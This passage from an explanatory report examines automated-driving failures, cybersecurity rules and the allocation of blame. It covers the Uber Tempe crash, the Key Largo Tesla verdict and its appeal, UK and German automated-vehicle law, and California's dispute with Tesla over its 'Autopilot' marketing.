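| Failed takeover | Driver and software each leave the steering to the other | STPA and tests with drivers | Works once the driver realises that nobody is steering |
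| Outside interference | An attacker sends the car false commands | Cybersecurity analysis | May fail if the attack affects the controls themselves |

Many crashes fit more than one row. The Xiaomi crash combined a late response to an obstacle with a takeover that probably came too late. Which row the Katy crash belongs in depends on whether the driver passed out or pressed the accelerator deliberately, which investigators have not settled.

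### Outside interference

ISO 26262 gives a lower rating to a failure that matters only in rare situations, but unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker who wants to cause a crash can wait for such a situation. An attacker may also be able to reach many cars of the same model at once. In 2015 two security researchers took over some functions of a moving Jeep through its internet connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

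Controllability is also harder to estimate. Drivers can usually overpower a lane-centring motor that pulls the wrong way. But in a car with steer-by-wire, the driver's override is an electronic signal, and an attack that blocked or changed it could leave the driver unable to steer. Engineers limit this risk by separating the steering and brakes from entertainment and internet systems, and by having the car check where commands come from.

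UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must show that it has a system for identifying threats, protecting its cars and responding to attacks, including after it has sold them. Guidance on BMW Group's press site lists a separate standard for cybersecurity engineering, ISO/SAE 21434, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. STPA also has a security version. *UniSTPA* (2025) credits it to Young and Leveson, who added information security to the search for unsafe actions.

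Owners can also tamper with their own cars, for instance by installing a device that defeats driver monitoring. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to protect a Level 2 system's software and hardware from unauthorised changes.

### Recent analyses and the driver they assume

Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, argue that ISO 26262's idea of controllability cannot apply directly to cars without drivers. They propose two measures instead. **Transferability** is the car's ability to pass control to a backup system and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. **Predictability** is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

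Shinde and colleagues also distinguish between the backup that engineers designed and the one the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. Suppose a lorry is designed to pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault, but roadworks have closed the shoulder and it can only stop in its lane. On their four-step scale, the achievable backup could be one class below the designed one. The company should then qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry off such roads. The proposal has no agreed pass marks yet, and they offer it as a supplement to the standards.

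This comparison would also suit Level 2 cars, where the designed backup is an attentive driver and the achievable one is whatever the owner does after months of use. Engineers who had assumed C2 controllability could check whether owners still met that standard a year later.

Two experiments published in 2026 test part of the assumption. *From Awareness to Intent* tests whether better displays help drivers with silent failures, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tests whether forces in the steering wheel help. Both measure how well people can supervise when they know they are in an experiment. *UniSTPA* extends hazard analysis to software in which one neural network does most of the driving, but it does not test what a supervisor would do.

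Evidence about long-term supervision therefore has to come mostly from cars already on the road. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their Level 2 systems in use. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is in "on" mode and either causes an injury needing medical attention or sets off safety equipment such as airbags. "On" mode includes stand-by, so a serious crash in the example where nobody was steering would count. But a system that detects a fault affecting the whole system must switch to "off" once it has stopped assisting. If the driver then fails to take over and crashes a few seconds later, the crash may not count.

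## Whether legal responsibility follows real control

Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, civil courts decide who compensates the victims, and regulators decide how a company may sell its cars. Because they apply different rules, a driver can be convicted over a crash for which the company has to pay damages. A driver can also be taken to court over a crash that the manufacturer did not have to report.

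### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control, which protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only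 the pilot can be at fault.

The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The public did not hear about it until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks moral crumple zones form most easily just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the software.

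She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence liability. She also warns that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights.

### The case for holding drivers responsible

The opposing argument is that drivers know what they are agreeing to. The driver of a Level 2 car has a licence and the manufacturer's instructions, and chooses to switch the system on. If the driver then reads messages and hits someone, they had no time to react because they were reading, so it seems odd to excuse them on that ground.

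Responsibility should depend partly on how a driver lost control, not only on what they could control in the last few seconds. A driver who gives up effective control by looking away deserves more blame than one whose car swerves into a barrier faster than anyone could respond. Automation complacency makes the two cases harder to separate, since a driver may choose each glance at a phone while the car's reliability makes such glances more likely.

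Supporters also say that excusing drivers would make them less vigilant. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Drivers who look away are already risking their own lives, so fear of prosecution may not deter them much more. Some of Google's volunteers looked away even though they knew cameras were filming them. The threat of liability may matter more to a company, which can change the design of every car it sells. Making the company pay part of the damages also does not excuse the driver.

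### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo running the company's experimental software, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

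| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classes her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
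| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 s later |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

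Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

This made a large difference. The car was roughly 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency, and was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that Uber allowed, it would have hit Herzberg at

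√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 metres per second, or about 18 mph.

The pedestrian might also have had time to get clear. Uber kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

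Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. But Vasquez had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone's records showed it was streaming a television programme.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

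### What happened to the operator and the company

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019, quoted in Jones Day, 2019). Jones Day, a law firm, notes that her office did not explain why. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

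Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

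Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB instead that her own phone was in her purse and the work phone was on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

It was reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive operator would have had at least two seconds. Vasquez had also completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she knew the system and her duty much better than most car owners do.

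Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone explains the treatment of Uber better. She worries that blaming the operator can hide other people who had as much control or more. People at Uber had decided to delay the braking, disable the Volvo's safety system and remove the second operator, and none of them faced charges. The company paid a settlement, but the only public finding of guilt was against the operator, whose failure Uber should have planned for.

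### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

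McGee had his foot on the accelerator. According to the trial evidence, this overrode Autopilot's speed control but not its steering, so the car kept to its lane while he looked for the phone, but its cruise control would not slow it down for the junction. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to warn him and brake if something was ahead. If so, he was relying on the car to brake while his foot was stopping part of the system from doing so.

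Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and the argument that drivers accept a known duty is much weaker against people who never agreed to supervise the car.

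In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that jurors valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives smaller figures because it includes only Tesla's share.

| | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
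| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage others. That brought the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the victims.

The verdict matches the control each party had fairly well. McGee could have stopped the car if he had been watching, and the jury gave him most of the blame. Tesla could have designed the system to monitor drivers more closely or prevent its use on that kind of road, as the plaintiffs argued. But a jury's percentages are a judgement about fault, and another jury could have divided it quite differently on the same evidence.

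### The appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), leading a coalition of business groups, objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages.

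Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would help Tesla only if the court counts just Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is more than the jury awarded.

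The Chamber's page on the case, last updated that same day, lists the appeal as pending. Reversing the punitive damages would not change how fault was divided, but a ruling that Tesla had no duty to design the car differently could put all the responsibility back on the driver.

### Three ways to write the law

In both crashes, a person was supposed to watch the road the whole time. Britain and Germany have written separate rules for cars that let people stop watching.

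| Legal design | When the human becomes responsible for the driving | Could they realistically act then? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous responsibility, for Level 2 cars | From the start | Only if they are attentive and the failure is slow enough | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | When they take control, or when the time allowed for a takeover runs out | Usually, if they are awake and the time is long enough | Not yet in full |
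| German Road Traffic Act, for conditional automation | When the car asks, or when it is obvious that they must take over | Usually after a request, less often without one | Yes, since June 2017 |

*Continuous responsibility* is the approach of UN Regulation 171 and of ordinary traffic law in most places. It is simple for the police, who can investigate a driver for running a red light without first establishing whether the software was on. In Katy, prosecutors charged the driver although Full Self-Driving had been engaged. The weakness of this approach is that the driver's duty stays the same however little time the car gives them to react. A court can still consider how much time the driver had when it decides whether they were careless, and a civil jury can assign part of the fault to the manufacturer, as in the Key Largo case.

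Under the *British Act*, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. A Level 2 car fails this test, so its driver remains fully responsible.

In an authorised car that may need a person to take over, the person in the driver's seat is the **user-in-charge**. While the software drives, they are immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If it speeds or hits a cyclist, the regulator deals with the company that obtained the authorisation. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance.

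The immunity normally lasts until the user takes control or fails to respond to a transition demand within a set period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to get ready and take control, but doesn't fix the number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, and must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

Suppose the car gives its user ten seconds to take over. If it hits a lorry after six seconds and the user has not touched the controls, the user has immunity. If the user instead grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane, they are driving, even though they may not yet understand what is around them. They could therefore become legally responsible before they have effective control. A court would then have to decide how much of the result to blame on the driver and how much on the situation the software left them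 in.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Until it starts, no British driver can rely on the immunity.

German law classes the person as the driver even while the software is driving. Drivers may turn away from the road and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car signals them to. They must also take over if they realise, or if it is obvious, that the conditions for using the system are no longer met. The car must signal early enough for the driver to respond, and it must record when control switches between the driver and the software.

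The duty to notice obvious problems is the hardest part to apply. A driver watching a film might reasonably be expected to notice other cars sounding their horns, but not that the road markings have disappeared. In the drifting-car example, a German driver using a Level 3 system would have three seconds to react and no request to take over. They would probably not be at fault if nothing had seemed wrong beforehand. A British user-in-charge would have a clearer defence, because the immunity would normally still apply without a transition demand.

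In Germany, crash victims can claim compensation without waiting to find out who was in control, because the car's registered keeper is generally liable either way, up to a legal maximum, and the insurer pays. British law similarly makes the insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes a crash, then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. These rules make it easier to avoid blaming the driver just because somebody has to pay.

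Very few Level 3 cars are on sale, so the German rules apply to hardly any new cars at the moment. The same may be true of the British rules when they come into force.

### What a product's name can change

A manufacturer that sells a system called Autopilot will find it harder to argue that drivers' overreliance on it was unforeseeable. Lawyers for victims can also argue that the advertising led buyers to expect more than the car delivered, or that it weakened the effect of the warnings in the manual.

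In the Key Largo case, Tesla argued after the trial that the jury should not have heard some of Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, and Judge Bloom rejected this. Before the trial, however, she had called the plaintiffs' use of some statements "misleading" and "manipulative" because they had been taken out of context, Hanson Bridgett reports. Victims also have to connect the advertising to the crash, which is hard to do if the driver chose to look for a phone but never believed what the name "Autopilot" implied.

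A regulator can act against a carmaker without a crash. In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and descriptions that Tesla had used since May 2021. The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements and still could not.

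An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* reports that the agency accepted the judge's findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) gives the period as 90 days and adds that Tesla could also have complied by confirming that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them.

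Tesla replied that "not one single customer" had come forward to report a problem. However, it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company would keep its licences, so Tesla never had to stop selling cars in the state.

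The British Act goes further and makes it a crime to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself, though this too depends on the government bringing the rules into force.

A clearer name helps drivers understand their job, which is part of what the tracing condition requires. It also helps the company in court, because a buyer of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" will find it harder to claim that nobody told them to watch the road. But the name doesn't give the driver any more time to react when the car makes a mistake.
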